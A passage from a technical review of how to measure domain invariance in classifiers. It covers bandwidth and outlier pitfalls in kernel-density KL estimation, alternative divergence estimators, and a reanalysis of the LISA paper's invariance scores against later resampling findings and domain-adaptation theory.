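For 1,000 samples of a single logit, Scott's rule gives a bandwidth of 0.25 times the data's standard deviation, and Silverman's gives 0.27. For two logits, both give 0.32. According to the SciPy documentation, automatic bandwidth selection tends to blur distributions with several peaks. This could matter for a group in which the classifier makes many mistakes, because the logits of correct and incorrect predictions may form separate clusters.

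The estimate of KL(A ‖ B) for one class then takes four steps.

1. Set aside some of domain A's samples.
2. Fit one density, p̂, to A's remaining samples and another, q̂, to B's samples.
3. Compute log p̂(z) − log q̂(z) at each of the samples set aside.
4. Average the results.

Repeating this for every class and every ordered pair of domains gives the terms of IP_kl. With one or two logits, one can instead integrate p̂ log(p̂/q̂) numerically over a grid. A grid with 100 points per logit has 10,000 points for two logits, but would have 10^124 for 62 logits.

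Step 1 prevents an upward bias. A sample used to fit p̂ lies at the peak of its own bump, which makes p̂ too high there, and q̂ has no matching bump. With 56 samples of two independent logits and Scott's bandwidth, reusing the samples that p̂ was fitted to adds roughly 0.2 nats to the estimate, even if both domains have the same distribution.

Yao and colleagues describe their method only as kernel density estimation. They don't give the kernel or the bandwidth in the paper, or say whether they evaluated the densities on held-out samples, though their released code may contain these details.

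### Bandwidth and the scale of the logits

Averaged over many random samples, a kernel density estimate equals the true density blurred by the kernel. The blurring adds h² to the variance. For logits that follow N(0, 1) at one hospital and N(1, 1) at another, the KL divergence between the blurred densities is

1 / (2(1 + h²)).

The true value is 0.5, but with h = 1 the blurred value is 0.25. Collecting more samples doesn't help if h stays the same.

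Now suppose a second network produces the same logits divided by ten. Its true divergence is still 0.5, but with h = 1 the blurred value falls to 0.01/(2 × 1.01) ≈ 0.005. This is about a hundredth of the true divergence, so the second network looks more invariant than it is.

This mistake is easy to make in scikit-learn, where *KernelDensity* uses a default bandwidth of 1.0 regardless of the data. Users can select Scott's or Silverman's rule instead, but scikit-learn (version 1.7.2, *_kde.py*) computes both from only the sample size n and the dimension d, without multiplying by the standard deviation. SciPy scales its kernel by the covariance of the data, so its bandwidth scales with the spread of the logits.

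The table shows the blurred value for 1,000 samples per hospital when the means are always one standard deviation apart. It leaves out random error.

| Standard deviation of the logit | True KL | scikit-learn, default | scikit-learn, Scott's rule | SciPy, Scott's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.07 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

The last row makes scikit-learn look better than it is, because a bandwidth much narrower than the data produces a noisy density. *Fixing KernelDensity's handling of data variance in scikit-learn*, a blog post that proposes a correction, shows both problems on normal samples. Scikit-learn's estimate was far too smooth with a standard deviation of 0.1 and too sensitive to noise with 10, while SciPy's estimates were reasonable in both cases.

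A fixed bandwidth also hides differences along directions in which the logits vary little. In the earlier example of two logits with a correlation of −0.9, shifting both logits by 3 gave a divergence of 90. Blurring with h = 1 reduces it to 8.2.

With a fixed bandwidth, as with a penalized probe, mixup and LISA could score lower than ERM just because their logits are smaller. On Waterbirds, LISA's score is 14 times lower than ERM's. Shrinkage alone could produce that ratio if the bandwidth h were 1, ERM's logits were widely spread, and LISA's logits had a standard deviation of about 0.28 within each group. This is only a possibility, because the paper doesn't report the spread of the logits, and the bandwidth may have been scaled to it. Shrinkage can't explain all the differences between methods, since mixup's score on Waterbirds is higher than ERM's.

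A fixed bandwidth might also explain why the MetaShift scores are higher for the logits than for the features. If the features vary by a few tenths and the logits by several units, a kernel of width 1 smooths out most of the difference between domains in the features but little of it in the logits.

### Small groups and outliers

On Waterbirds, half of the nonzero terms in IP_kl involve the 56 training images of waterbirds on land. Even if both densities were known exactly, the average of the log ratio over 56 images would be imprecise. For a true divergence of 0.5 between two normal distributions with equal spread, the standard error of this average is 1/√56 = 0.13. If the researcher sets aside only 11 of the images for evaluation, the standard error is 0.30.

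The other direction of the divergence requires evaluating q̂, fitted to the 56 images, on images of waterbirds on water. Some of these images may have logits far from all 56 samples, where a Gaussian kernel is extremely small. At ten bandwidths from the nearest sample, the exponential factor is at most exp(−10²/2), so the log ratio is about 50 nats. One such image among 1,000 adds 0.05 nats to the average, and one among 56 adds 0.9.

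This penalty depends more on the bandwidth than on the data. Halving h puts the same image 20 bandwidths away and raises its contribution to about 200 nats, while doubling h lowers it to about 12. The true log ratio might be much smaller, because the real density may fall off more slowly than a Gaussian kernel.

Beyond about 39 bandwidths, the exponential rounds to zero in double-precision arithmetic, which makes the log ratio infinite. Some programmers avoid this by adding a small constant to each density. With a constant of 10^−10, log q̂ can't fall below −23, so the constant effectively sets the penalty for every distant image. Computing the log density directly, as both SciPy and scikit-learn allow, avoids the numerical problem, but the penalties remain very large.

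### Why features are harder than logits

Kernel density estimates become much less accurate as the number of dimensions grows. *A quantile-copula approach to conditional density estimation* (2007) states that, for a d-dimensional density with bounded second derivatives, the best achievable error from n samples is proportional to n^(−2/(d+4)), which requires a bandwidth proportional to n^(−1/(d+4)). *A Tutorial on Kernel Density Estimation and Recent Advances* (2017) notes that no other method can improve on this rate without assuming a smoother density.

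| What the density describes | Dimensions | Error proportional to | Increase in samples needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin between two logits | 1 | n^(−0.40) | 5.7 times |
| Two logits | 2 | n^(−0.33) | 8 times |
| Logits of a 62-class FMoW classifier | 62 | n^(−0.03) | 8.6 billion times |
| Features of DenseNet-121 | 1,024 | n^(−0.002) | 5 × 10^154 times |

For a two-class model, density estimates converge faster for the margin than for both logits, which is another reason to use the margin. Without further assumptions, no realistic dataset is big enough to estimate the density of a large network's features.

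Yao and colleagues nevertheless used kernel density estimation for their feature-level score, IR_kl. On Waterbirds the features have 2,048 dimensions, but 56 images can span at most 55. SciPy's function doesn't support data confined to a lower-dimensional subspace, so they probably used a different tool or reduced the number of dimensions first, though they don't report which.

Their results for Colored MNIST strongly suggest a numerical problem. The table gives them in units of 100 million, with 1.683 for ERM, 4.392 for mixup and 0.421 for LISA. Scores on the other three datasets lie between 0.6 and 8.8 with no multiplier.

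Without the zero terms in the average, ERM's mean divergence is about 3.4 × 10^8 nats. If a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth h produced this value, a typical distance r between a point and the other domain's samples would satisfy r²/(2h²) ≈ 3.4 × 10^8, so r would be about 26,000 bandwidths for ERM. The same calculation gives about 13,000 for LISA.

At such distances the score is essentially a squared distance divided by the squared bandwidth, and no longer measures how much two distributions overlap. Halving all the features would therefore reduce it to a quarter without removing any information about colour. LISA's score is a quarter of ERM's, so halving ERM's features would produce the same improvement.

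The estimated divergence could be very large even if both sets of samples come from the same distribution. This can happen when the bandwidth is tiny compared with the spacing of the samples and the researcher evaluates p̂ on the samples used to fit it, because every sample then has a high density under its own domain's estimate and almost none under the other's.

### Alternatives to kernel density estimation

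KL divergence is well known to be hard to estimate. *NICO++* (2022), which introduced a benchmark for classifiers in new domains, gives this difficulty as a reason for measuring the shift between domains in other ways. Several alternatives avoid the bandwidth problem, but each makes its own assumptions.

The simplest is to assume that the logits in each group follow a normal distribution. With estimated means μ_A and μ_B and covariance matrices Σ_A and Σ_B, the divergence is

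KL(A ‖ B) = ½ [ tr(Σ_B⁻¹ Σ_A) + (μ_B − μ_A)ᵀ Σ_B⁻¹ (μ_B − μ_A) − d + log( det Σ_B / det Σ_A ) ].

Fitting a Gaussian to two logits requires only five parameters per group, which can be estimated reasonably well from 56 images. Rescaling the logits does not change the resulting divergence, but the fit ignores differences in shape, such as a second peak. For 2,048 features, each covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries. Li and colleagues avoided estimating these by treating each feature separately, but this ignores correlations, so many small differences that would be obvious in combination can look negligible.

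Nearest-neighbour methods estimate the density around a point from the distance to nearby samples. *Irreversibility and symmetry breaking in the creation and annihilation of defects* (2025), a physics paper that uses KL divergence to study living matter, gives the steps. For each of the n samples from A, let ρ_i be the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among A's other samples, and ν_i the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among B's m samples. A ball of radius ρ_i contains k of A's n − 1 other samples, so the density of A is roughly k/(n − 1) divided by the volume of the ball. The same reasoning gives B's density from ν_i. The volume of a ball is proportional to its radius to the power d, so the average log ratio is

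KL(A ‖ B) ≈ (d/n) Σ_i log(ν_i / ρ_i) + log( m / (n − 1) ).

The estimator uses distances only as ratios, so the scale of the logits doesn't matter. Outliers also matter less, because a point's contribution grows only logarithmically with distance. With two logits, a point ten times further from B's samples than from A's contributes 2 log 10 = 4.6 nats.

*A New Estimator of Kullback–Leibler Divergence via Shannon Entropy* (2026) recommends nearest neighbours particularly when the number of dimensions is moderate and kernel estimates become unstable. *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* (2026) compares samples with a known distribution. In that setting, the standard k-nearest-neighbour estimator is biased even with unlimited data, by 0.58 nats for k = 1. One remedy is to let k depend on the data. When both distributions are estimated from samples, as with two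 hospitals, using the same k for both makes the biases cancel in the limit.

Overlapping patches are a more serious problem on Camelyon17. A patch's nearest neighbour in its own hospital may be an almost identical patch from the same slide, while its nearest neighbour in another hospital always comes from a different slide. If this halves ρ_i, it adds 2 log 2 = 1.4 nats to the KL estimate for two logits and 710 nats for 1,024 features. Excluding neighbours from the same slide avoids this.

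A third approach estimates the density ratio directly with a classifier. If the two domains supply equal numbers of training examples, the log-odds from a within-class probe estimate log(p/q), and their average over held-out examples from A estimates KL(A ‖ B). If the numbers are unequal, the researcher first subtracts log(n_A/n_B) from the log-odds. The probe must be able to represent the true log ratio, which a plain logistic regression can't do for N(0, 1) and N(0, 9).

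The probe's training loss affects which errors it makes. In *Binary Losses for Density Ratio Estimation*, Zellinger (2025) derives the weight that a loss implicitly gives to squared errors at each value c of the ratio p/q. For the logistic loss it is 1/(c(1 + c)), so an error of a given size counts a thousand times more at a ratio of 0.1 than at a ratio of 10. This suits KL(A ‖ B) poorly because A's examples tend to have large ratios, though the imbalance is milder for relative errors, which matter more than absolute ones because KL divergence uses the logarithm of the ratio. One loss designed for KL estimation has weight 1/c, which counts relative errors in proportion to how often they occur among A's examples.

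Zellinger also constructs losses that give large ratios more weight than small ones. Using these losses to choose settings for 11 domain-adaptation algorithms improved the average results on 484 tasks. The experiment didn't measure the accuracy of KL estimates, so it's only indirect evidence that the losses would improve estimates of logit KL divergence.

*Overcoming Saturation in Density Ratio Estimation by Iterated Regularization* (Gruber, Holzleitner et al., 2024) shows that for a large family of kernel-based ratio estimators, the guaranteed rate at which error falls with more data stops improving once the true ratio is smooth enough. The proposed remedy is to refit the model several times, each time penalizing its distance from the previous fit instead of from zero. The paper also cites earlier work on the difficulties that arise when the two densities are very different. For example,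 if a logistic regression perfectly separates the data from two hospitals, its weights grow without limit unless they are penalized. With a penalty, the estimated divergence depends mainly on the penalty's strength.

### Distances that do not use a density ratio

Researchers can also give up KL divergence and choose a measure that stays finite when the domains don't overlap. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares how similar samples are within and between domains:

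MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2 E[k(a, b)].

Here a and a′ are independent samples from A, b and b′ are independent samples from B, and k is a similarity function such as exp(−‖a − b‖²/(2h²)). With this choice MMD² cannot exceed 2, so a few outliers can't dominate it, but it still depends on the bandwidth h.

Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance A's samples would have to move for their distribution to match B's. It needs no bandwidth, but it has the same units as the logits, so shrinking the logits shrinks the distance. In the earlier example where 1% of B's logits are outliers around 15, it is 0.15.

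The table compares these measures for N(0, 1) and N(1, 1), assuming unlimited data.

| Measure | Main assumption or choice | Value | After dividing all logits by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, Gaussian fit | normal distributions | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| KL, kernel density with h = 1 | bandwidth | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| KL, nearest neighbours | density nearly constant around each sample | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| KL, unpenalized logistic regression | linear log ratio | 0.5 | 0.5 |
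| MMD² with h = 1 | similarity function | 0.18 | 0.010 |
| Wasserstein distance | meaningful units | 1 | 0.1 |

Many researchers use these distances for training rather than measurement. *Domain Divergences* (2020), a survey of work on language data, reports that later versions of one common training method dropped MMD, possibly because it had performed poorly. The survey suggests using Wasserstein distance to make training more stable. Neither point shows which measure is best for comparing finished models.

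*CFL* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2025) proposes a distance based on characteristic functions, E[exp(i w · x)], which are averages of waves with different frequencies w. The method computes these averages directly from the samples, without estimating a density in many dimensions. The distance is the mean squared difference between two domains' averages. With frequencies drawn from a normal distribution, a distance of this kind is equivalent to MMD with a Gaussian similarity function.

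On PACS, the distance between cartoons and sketches fell from 0.107 for a pretrained network to 0.024 after training with the same distance as a penalty. The distance between photographs and art paintings, which the training didn't use, fell from 0.044 to 0.002. But every characteristic function approaches 1 as the features shrink towards zero, so smaller features could explain part of the decrease. Rescaling both networks' features to the same spread would test this.

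### Checking a published or new estimate

Rescaling is equally useful for kernel density estimates. For each network, the researcher can subtract the overall mean of the logits and divide by their typical within-class standard deviation, using the same two numbers for every domain. This doesn't change the true KL divergence, so any large change in the score comes from the estimation method. Standardizing each domain separately would be a mistake because it would make N(0, 1) and N(1, 1) identical.

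The next check is to repeat the calculation with a range of bandwidths, for example from a quarter to four times the value from Scott's rule. For N(0, 1) and N(1, 1), the blurred KL divergence falls from 0.47 at h = 0.25 to 0.40 at h = 0.5, 0.25 at h = 1 and 0.03 at h = 4. A comparison between two training methods is more convincing if their order is the same at every bandwidth. The researcher can choose a single bandwidth for the main result by maximizing the average log density of held-out samples.

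To estimate how large the KL divergence would be if the domains did not differ, the researcher shuffles the domain labels within each class, as for a control probe, and recomputes the divergence in the same way after each shuffle. After a few hundred shuffles, the average shows the method's bias and the spread shows its random error. If the real score lies within the range of the shuffled scores, the data provide no clear evidence of a difference. On Camelyon17, all samples from the same slide must receive the same domain label in each shuffle.

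Each network needs its own shuffled scores, because the bias depends on the shape and scale of the network's logits. For example, LISA's score of 0.134 on Waterbirds would be much weaker evidence of a domain difference if shuffling gave 0.12 than if it gave 0.01. Subtracting the shuffled average from the real score is only a rough correction, since the bias may change when the domains really differ.

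Bootstrap intervals show how precise a score is. The usual procedure is to repeatedly draw images with replacement from each group and recompute the score. The researcher should separate the fitting and evaluation samples before resampling, because otherwise copies of the same image can end up in both and inflate the estimate. Duplicates also distort nearest-neighbour estimates because the distance between them is zero, so drawing smaller subsets without replacement is safer. Neither method can account for kinds of image that are missing from a group of 56, or for differences between training runs.

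## Published experiments that report both measures

In Yao and colleagues' 2022 results, LISA had the lowest domain-prediction accuracy and the lowest logit KL divergence on all four datasets, but the order of the other five methods often differs between the two measures. Later work suggests that much of LISA's benefit may come from how often each kind of image appears in training rather than from mixing images.

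### The 2022 results

The tables below list both measures with accuracies from the same paper. For Colored MNIST and Waterbirds, the accuracy is for the combination of class and domain where the method is least accurate, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Colored MNIST: domain prediction | KL | Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds: domain prediction | KL | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
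| ERM | 82.85% | 6.286 | 0.0% | 94.99% | 1.888 | 63.7% |
| Mixup | 92.34% | 4.737 | 3.1% | 94.49% | 2.912 | 56.2% |
| IRM | 69.42% | 7.755 | 70.3% | 95.12% | 1.122 | 75.6% |
| IB-IRM | 74.72% | 1.004 | 70.7% | 94.78% | 3.563 | 76.5% |
| V-REx | 63.58% | 3.190 | 70.2% | 93.32% | 3.791 | 73.6% |
| LISA | 58.42% | 0.567 | 73.3% | 90.28% | 0.134 | 89.2% |

For Camelyon17, the accuracy is the average at the test hospital over ten runs. For MetaShift, it is worst-group accuracy over three runs. The ± values are standard deviations.

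| Method | Camelyon17: domain prediction | KL | Test accuracy | MetaShift: domain prediction | KL | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 49.43% | 1.536 | 70.3 ± 6.4% | 67.98% | 1.205 | 52.1 ± 0.4% |
| Mixup | 52.79% | 0.790 | 71.2 ± 5.3% | 69.36% | 1.171 | 51.3 ± 0.7% |
| IRM | 47.96% | 0.875 | 64.2 ± 8.1% | 67.59% | 1.148 | 51.8 ± 0.8% |
| IB-IRM | 48.37% | 0.756 | 68.9 ± 6.1% | 67.39% | 1.115 | 52.3 ± 1.0% |
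| V-REx | 61.38% | 1.281 | 71.5 ± 8.3% | 68.38% | 1.094 | 51.6 ± 1.8% |
| LISA | 45.15% | 0.723 | 77.1 ± 6.5% | 66.01% | 1.001 | 54.2 ± 0.7% |

The paper reports no error bars for either measure, but recent experiments on other networks give a rough idea of the noise. Error bars were 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points for the pooled year probes of Jiang and colleagues, and 0.9 to 2.2 points for the within-class probes of Nguyen and colleagues (2026). On Waterbirds, the five methods other than LISA are all within 1.8 points of each other, so retraining the networks could easily change the order of these methods.

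LISA has the lowest domain-prediction accuracy on all four datasets, which is unlikely to be luck. If the six methods were ranked at random, this would happen only about once in 1,300 tries. A systematic error could still favour LISA on every dataset. One possible source is small logits on Colored MNIST and Waterbirds, where LISA averages the labels of some pairs, which could shrink its logits. On Camelyon17 and MetaShift, LISA combines only images of the same class, so it doesn't average labels.

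The Colored MNIST results also give a clue about which images the probe used. Yao and colleagues flip a random quarter of the class labels, so a classifier that ignores colour can reach at most 75% accuracy. LISA's average accuracy was 74.0%, which implies that it identified the true class about 98% of the time. If colour follows the flipped labels, as in Arjovsky and colleagues' version, it matches the true class in 65% of training images. A probe could then predict the colour with about 64% accuracy by copying LISA's class predictions.

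LISA's reported score is only 58.4%, so the probe's data probably included test images, in which the usual colours are reversed. Across all 60,000 images, the class label would predict the colour about 52% of the time. Against that baseline, LISA's logits contain some information about colour.

### Where the two measures disagree

On Waterbirds, V-REx has lower domain-prediction accuracy than ERM (93.32% against 94.99%) but about twice the KL divergence (3.791 against 1.888). On Camelyon17, V-REx has by far the highest domain-prediction accuracy, but its KL divergence is lower than ERM's. V-REx's test accuracy on Camelyon17 is 1.2 points higher than ERM's, but the standard error of that difference is about 3.3 points, so test accuracy can't settle which measure is right about V-REx on that dataset.

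The two measures disagree more strikingly on Colored MNIST. IRM has a higher KL divergence than ERM (7.755 against 6.286), although its worst-group accuracy is 70.3% and ERM's is zero. ERM clearly relies on colour, and its domain-prediction accuracy is correspondingly higher than IRM's (82.85% against 69.42%).

IRM's two scores are also hard to reconcile with each other. Without the zero terms, its mean KL divergence is 15.5 nats. Two normal distributions with equal spread would have to be 5.6 standard deviations apart to produce that value, and a within-class probe could then predict the colour with 99.7% accuracy. A few extreme logits or an unsuitable bandwidth in the density estimates could explain why the pooled probe did so much worse.

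Spearman's rank correlation summarizes how closely the two measures agree on the ranking of the methods. It is 1 if the rankings are the same and −1 if they are reversed. The values below come from the scores in the tables above.

| Methods compared | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | Camelyon17 | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.49 | −0.09 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Without LISA | 0.10 | −0.90 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

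Most of the agreement comes from LISA ranking first on both measures. The two rankings of the other five methods agree little on any dataset, and on Waterbirds one is almost the reverse of the other.

Six methods are too few to estimate the true correlation. With six methods, a correlation must reach 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and none of these does. With five methods, random orderings give a correlation of at least 0.9 in either direction 8% of the time, so the chance of at least one such correlation across four independent datasets is 29%. The Waterbirds result is therefore weak evidence that the two measures tend to be negatively correlated. The results show that a low score on one measure doesn't imply a low score on the other.

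### Risk variance and gradient norm

The two additional measures in the LISA paper's appendix are risk variance, the variance of the average loss across domains, and gradient norm, which comes from IRM's training penalty. For each domain, gradient norm considers the average loss R_d(w) after multiplying all the logits by w, and then averages the squared slope at w = 1:

IP_norm = (1/|D|) Σ_d ( dR_d(w)/dw at w = 1 )².

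This is zero if no small rescaling of the logits would reduce the loss in any domain. Lower values are again supposed to mean stronger invariance.

| Method | Colored MNIST: variance | Norm | Waterbirds: variance | Norm | Camelyon17: variance | Norm | MetaShift: variance | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 12.05 | 1.116 | 0.246 | 1.578 | 0.0150 | 1.296 | 1.882 | 1.091 |
| Mixup | 0.277 | 1.535 | 0.147 | 1.863 | 0.0180 | 0.399 | 0.266 | 0.199 |
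| IRM | 0.011 | 0.091 | 0.124 | 0.980 | 0.0201 | 0.527 | 0.875 | 0.232 |
| IB-IRM | 0.007 | 0.623 | 0.207 | 0.881 | 0.0329 | 0.689 | 0.568 | 0.168 |
| V-REx | 0.006 | 0.029 | 0.126 | 0.833 | 0.0106 | 0.964 | 0.422 | 0.368 |
| LISA | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.054 | 0.0001 | 0.308 | 0.239 | 0.135 |

LISA again has the lowest risk variance and gradient norm on every dataset. Both measures agree with domain-prediction accuracy when comparing V-REx with ERM on Waterbirds and IRM with ERM on Colored MNIST, but they agree with KL divergence when comparing V-REx with ERM on Camelyon17. These results give only limited support to either diagnostic, because V-REx was designed to reduce risk variance and IRM to reduce gradient norm.

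Without LISA, gradient norm correlates positively with domain-prediction accuracy on all four datasets, with rank correlations from 0.2 on Camelyon17 to 1.0 on Colored MNIST. Its correlation with KL divergence ranges from −0.6 to 0.7. Risk variance has no consistent relationship with either diagnostic, and on Camelyon17 its correlation with both is −0.8.

A high gradient norm can result from overconfidence alone. Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time in every domain and always assigns a probability of 99.3% to its prediction. Its gradient norm is 0.22, even though it behaves the same in every domain. If it made the same predictions with a probability of 90%, the gradient norm would be zero. This may explain why mixup, which discourages overconfidence, reduces the gradient norm by more than two-thirds on Camelyon17 and MetaShift while barely changing accuracy.

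Yao and colleagues define risk variance over the test domains, but Camelyon17 has only one test hospital, so its risk variance would be zero. They must have included other hospitals, but the paper doesn't identify them.

### Resampling as a rival explanation

Choosing which images to combine also changes how often each kind of image appears in training. In *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup*, Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad (2024) argued that this side effect explains some or all of the improvement from methods like LISA.

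Suppose a training procedure draws one image at random and pairs it with an image of a different class. With two classes, every pair contains one image of each, so the training data become perfectly balanced. With C classes, if class i makes up a share p_i of the dataset, its expected share among the second images is

(1 − p_i) / (C − 1).

Suppose three classes have shares of 70%, 20% and 10%, and each image is paired with a second image from a different class. The second images then have shares of 15%, 40% and 45%. The combined shares are 42.5%, 30% and 27.5%, which are much more even than the original ones. Teney and colleagues proved that pairing different classes never makes the class distribution less uniform, as measured by its entropy.

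On Waterbirds, LISA uses its two kinds of pairs equally often. The table gives the expected share of each kind of image, calculated from the training counts. Teney and colleagues measured proportions within two percentage points of these.

| Sampling | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data (ERM) | 73.0% | 3.8% | 1.2% | 22.0% |
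| Same class, different background | 38.4% | 38.4% | 11.6% | 11.6% |
| Same background, different class | 37.1% | 12.9% | 37.1% | 12.9% |
| Equal shares for all combinations | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Both kinds of pair remove the association between bird and background before any mixing. LISA's implementation may balance the data further, because each training step on these datasets samples a batch from every combination of class and domain, according to the paper's appendix.

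To separate the effects of resampling and mixing, Teney and colleagues selected pairs as in selective mixup but trained on the images without mixing them. They dropped half the images at random to keep the batch size the same. They tested every selection rule based on class and domain, with nine random seeds, on most of five datasets.

On Waterbirds, the best selection rule paired images with the same background but different classes. Even with mixing, it did no better than resampling the data so that every combination of class and background had an equal share. Teney and colleagues concluded that the rule's advantage on this dataset comes entirely from resampling. For their main results, they trained only a linear classifier on frozen features, but fine-tuning the whole network gave similar results.

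The other datasets gave a more mixed picture:

- On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not, the best selection rule worked even better without mixing.
- On hospital records labelled by whether the patient was readmitted, the majority class made up 78.2% of the training data but only 66.5% of the test data. The best methods drew 64.3% of their examples from that class, and mixing made almost no difference.
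- On preprint titles, resampling and mixing both helped, and their benefits added up.
- On yearbook portraits, mixing images of the same class improved accuracy although it doesn't change the class shares, so the mixing itself must have helped.

Resampling should help only if the test data are more balanced than the training data. Teney and colleagues checked this by swapping the training and test periods of the yearbook dataset, so that the classes became less balanced at test time. As predicted, the methods that had improved accuracy on the original dataset now reduced it.

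The LISA paper contains evidence for the same explanation. When Yao and colleagues gave every combination of class and domain the same number of training images, ERM scored slightly higher than LISA on both Waterbirds (88.1% vs. 87.1%) and Colored MNIST (73.7% vs. 73.2%). They took this as evidence that LISA works by removing the association between class and domain. The results support that interpretation, but they also show that balanced data can remove the association without LISA.

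LISA's low scores may still describe its logits accurately, but mixing images may not have caused them. On Waterbirds, LISA reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.2%, compared with 88.0% for upweighting rare combinations and 90.6% for GroupDRO, which concentrates training on the combination with the highest loss. The paper reports no invariance scores for upweighting or GroupDRO. If a network trained on balanced data had the same domain-prediction accuracy and KL divergence as LISA, there would be no reason to attribute LISA's scores to mixing.

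Class balancing can't explain LISA's scores on Camelyon17, where the classes are already balanced. On this dataset, LISA combines patches of the same class regardless of hospital, so it leaves the proportions of classes and hospitals unchanged. Combining patches may therefore have helped, but it isn't clear that combining patches from different hospitals mattered. A variant that combined only patches with the same class and hospital reached 75.5% test accuracy, compared with 77.1% for LISA, a difference well within the noise.

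In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) evaluated training methods, including LISA, on text classification when the association between source and label changes after training. They found that rebalancing the training data to remove this association was still a strong baseline.

### How later papers measure invariance

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Domain Feature Augmentation for Domain Generalization*, compared LISA with their own method, XDomainMix, which combines parts of the features instead of the images. They kept risk variance but replaced domain prediction and KL divergence with a distance between covariance matrices:

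(1/(|Y| · |D|)) Σ_y Σ_d Σ_d′ ‖C_d^y − C_d′^y‖².

Here C_d^y is the covariance matrix of the features for class y in domain d, and the squared norm is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries. The distance is easier to compute than a KL divergence between feature distributions, but it ignores the feature means. If staining moved all of a hospital's features by the same amount, the distance would be zero even though a linear probe might identify the hospital perfectly.

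The table compares ERM with LISA. TerraIncognita contains photographs of wild animals from four locations, and DomainNet contains images in six styles. Risk variance is in thousandths. Accuracy is for test domains, and for FMoW it is the accuracy on the worst group.

| Dataset | Covariance distance: ERM | LISA | Risk variance: ERM | LISA | Accuracy: ERM | LISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 0.47 ± 0.18 | 0.19 ± 0.05 | 1.55 ± 0.27 | 1.81 ± 1.14 | 70.3% | 77.1% |
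| FMoW | 0.35 ± 0.09 | 0.29 ± 0.05 | 139 ± 50 | 111 ± 15 | 32.3% | 35.5% |
| PACS | 0.69 ± 0.12 | 0.04 ± 0.00 | 9.89 ± 2.09 | 3.02 ± 0.47 | 85.5% | 83.1% |
| TerraIncognita | 0.50 ± 0.09 | 0.13 ± 0.01 | 12.7 ± 2.6 | 9.39 ± 0.51 | 46.1% | 47.2% |
| DomainNet | 3.60 ± 0.38 | 0.72 ± 0.06 | 553 ± 27 | 520 ± 12 | 43.8% | 42.3% |

LISA has a lower covariance distance than ERM on every dataset, but its risk variance on Camelyon17 is no lower. In the 2022 paper, LISA's risk variance on that dataset was 150 times lower than ERM's. Liu and colleagues used only the training hospitals, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but they show that LISA's large advantage depends on which hospitals the calculation includes.

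On PACS and DomainNet, LISA appears more invariant than ERM on both measures but is less accurate. Its covariance distance could be lower partly because its features are smaller. Halving every feature would divide each covariance by four and the squared distance by 16, and LISA's distance on PACS is about a 17th of ERM's. XDomainMix has an even lower distance on PACS, at 0.02, and the highest accuracy of the eight methods compared, at 86.4%.

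More recent papers also combine classifier-based and distribution-based measures, but with different formulas from LISA's. Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested increasingly strong invariance penalties on PACS. Within-class probe accuracy and the discrepancy between domains both fell at every step, so the two measures ranked all six settings identically. Such agreement is more likely when only the strength of one penalty varies than when the training methods differ. At the strongest setting, the probe's accuracy was 34.6%, close to chance for three domains, but the classifier's accuracy in the new domain had also fallen to 16.1%.

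*Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (2026) compares pairs of PACS image styles instead of training methods. It uses linear separability, the overlap between nearest neighbours, and Bhattacharyya distance, which is −log ∫ √(pq) for two densities p and q. All three measures ranked the pairs in the same order, and that order matched how different the styles look. Large differences between image styles may be easier to rank consistently than the small differences between training methods on Waterbirds or MetaShift.

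## Whether less domain information means better accuracy in new domains

Most people who measure invariance hope that it will help a classifier stay accurate in new domains. A well-known theorem partly supports this hope, but a classifier can have perfectly invariant features and still be wrong on every example in a new domain. In published experiments, invariance scores are only weakly related to accuracy in new domains, and networks that transfer well often retain most of their domain information.

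### The bound on target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied classifiers that learn from labelled examples in a source domain and must then work in a target domain with few or no labels. Apart from sampling error, their bound for any classifier h in a class H, such as all linear classifiers, is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH + λ.

Here ε_S and ε_T are the error rates in the source and target domains, and λ is the lowest total error, ε_S + ε_T, that any single classifier in H can achieve. The middle term is a variant of the H-divergence that uses the regions where two classifiers in H disagree, instead of the regions that a single classifier picks out.

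To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. In the target domain, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. The probability that they disagree differs between the domains by at most ½ d_HΔH. In the source domain, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so the probability that they disagree there is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Adding these up gives the bound.

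The middle term depends on domain-prediction accuracy. With two equally large domains, the term equals 2a − 1, where a is the best accuracy of a probe that can represent all the regions of disagreement. A probe accuracy of 60% adds 20 percentage points to the bound. An accuracy of 75% adds 50 points, and with two classes the bound then no longer guarantees better accuracy than random guessing.

An ordinary linear probe can also underestimate the middle term, which makes the computed bound too low. In the earlier example of N(0, 1) and N(0, 9), the best single cut-off gives a probability gap of 0.24 between the domains. But two classifiers with one cut-off each can disagree on the interval between −1.57 and 1.57, where the gap is 0.48.

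The larger difficulty is λ, which depends on labels from the target domain. Methods such as DANN reduce the first two terms and rely on λ staying small.

### Invariant features that fail in the target domain

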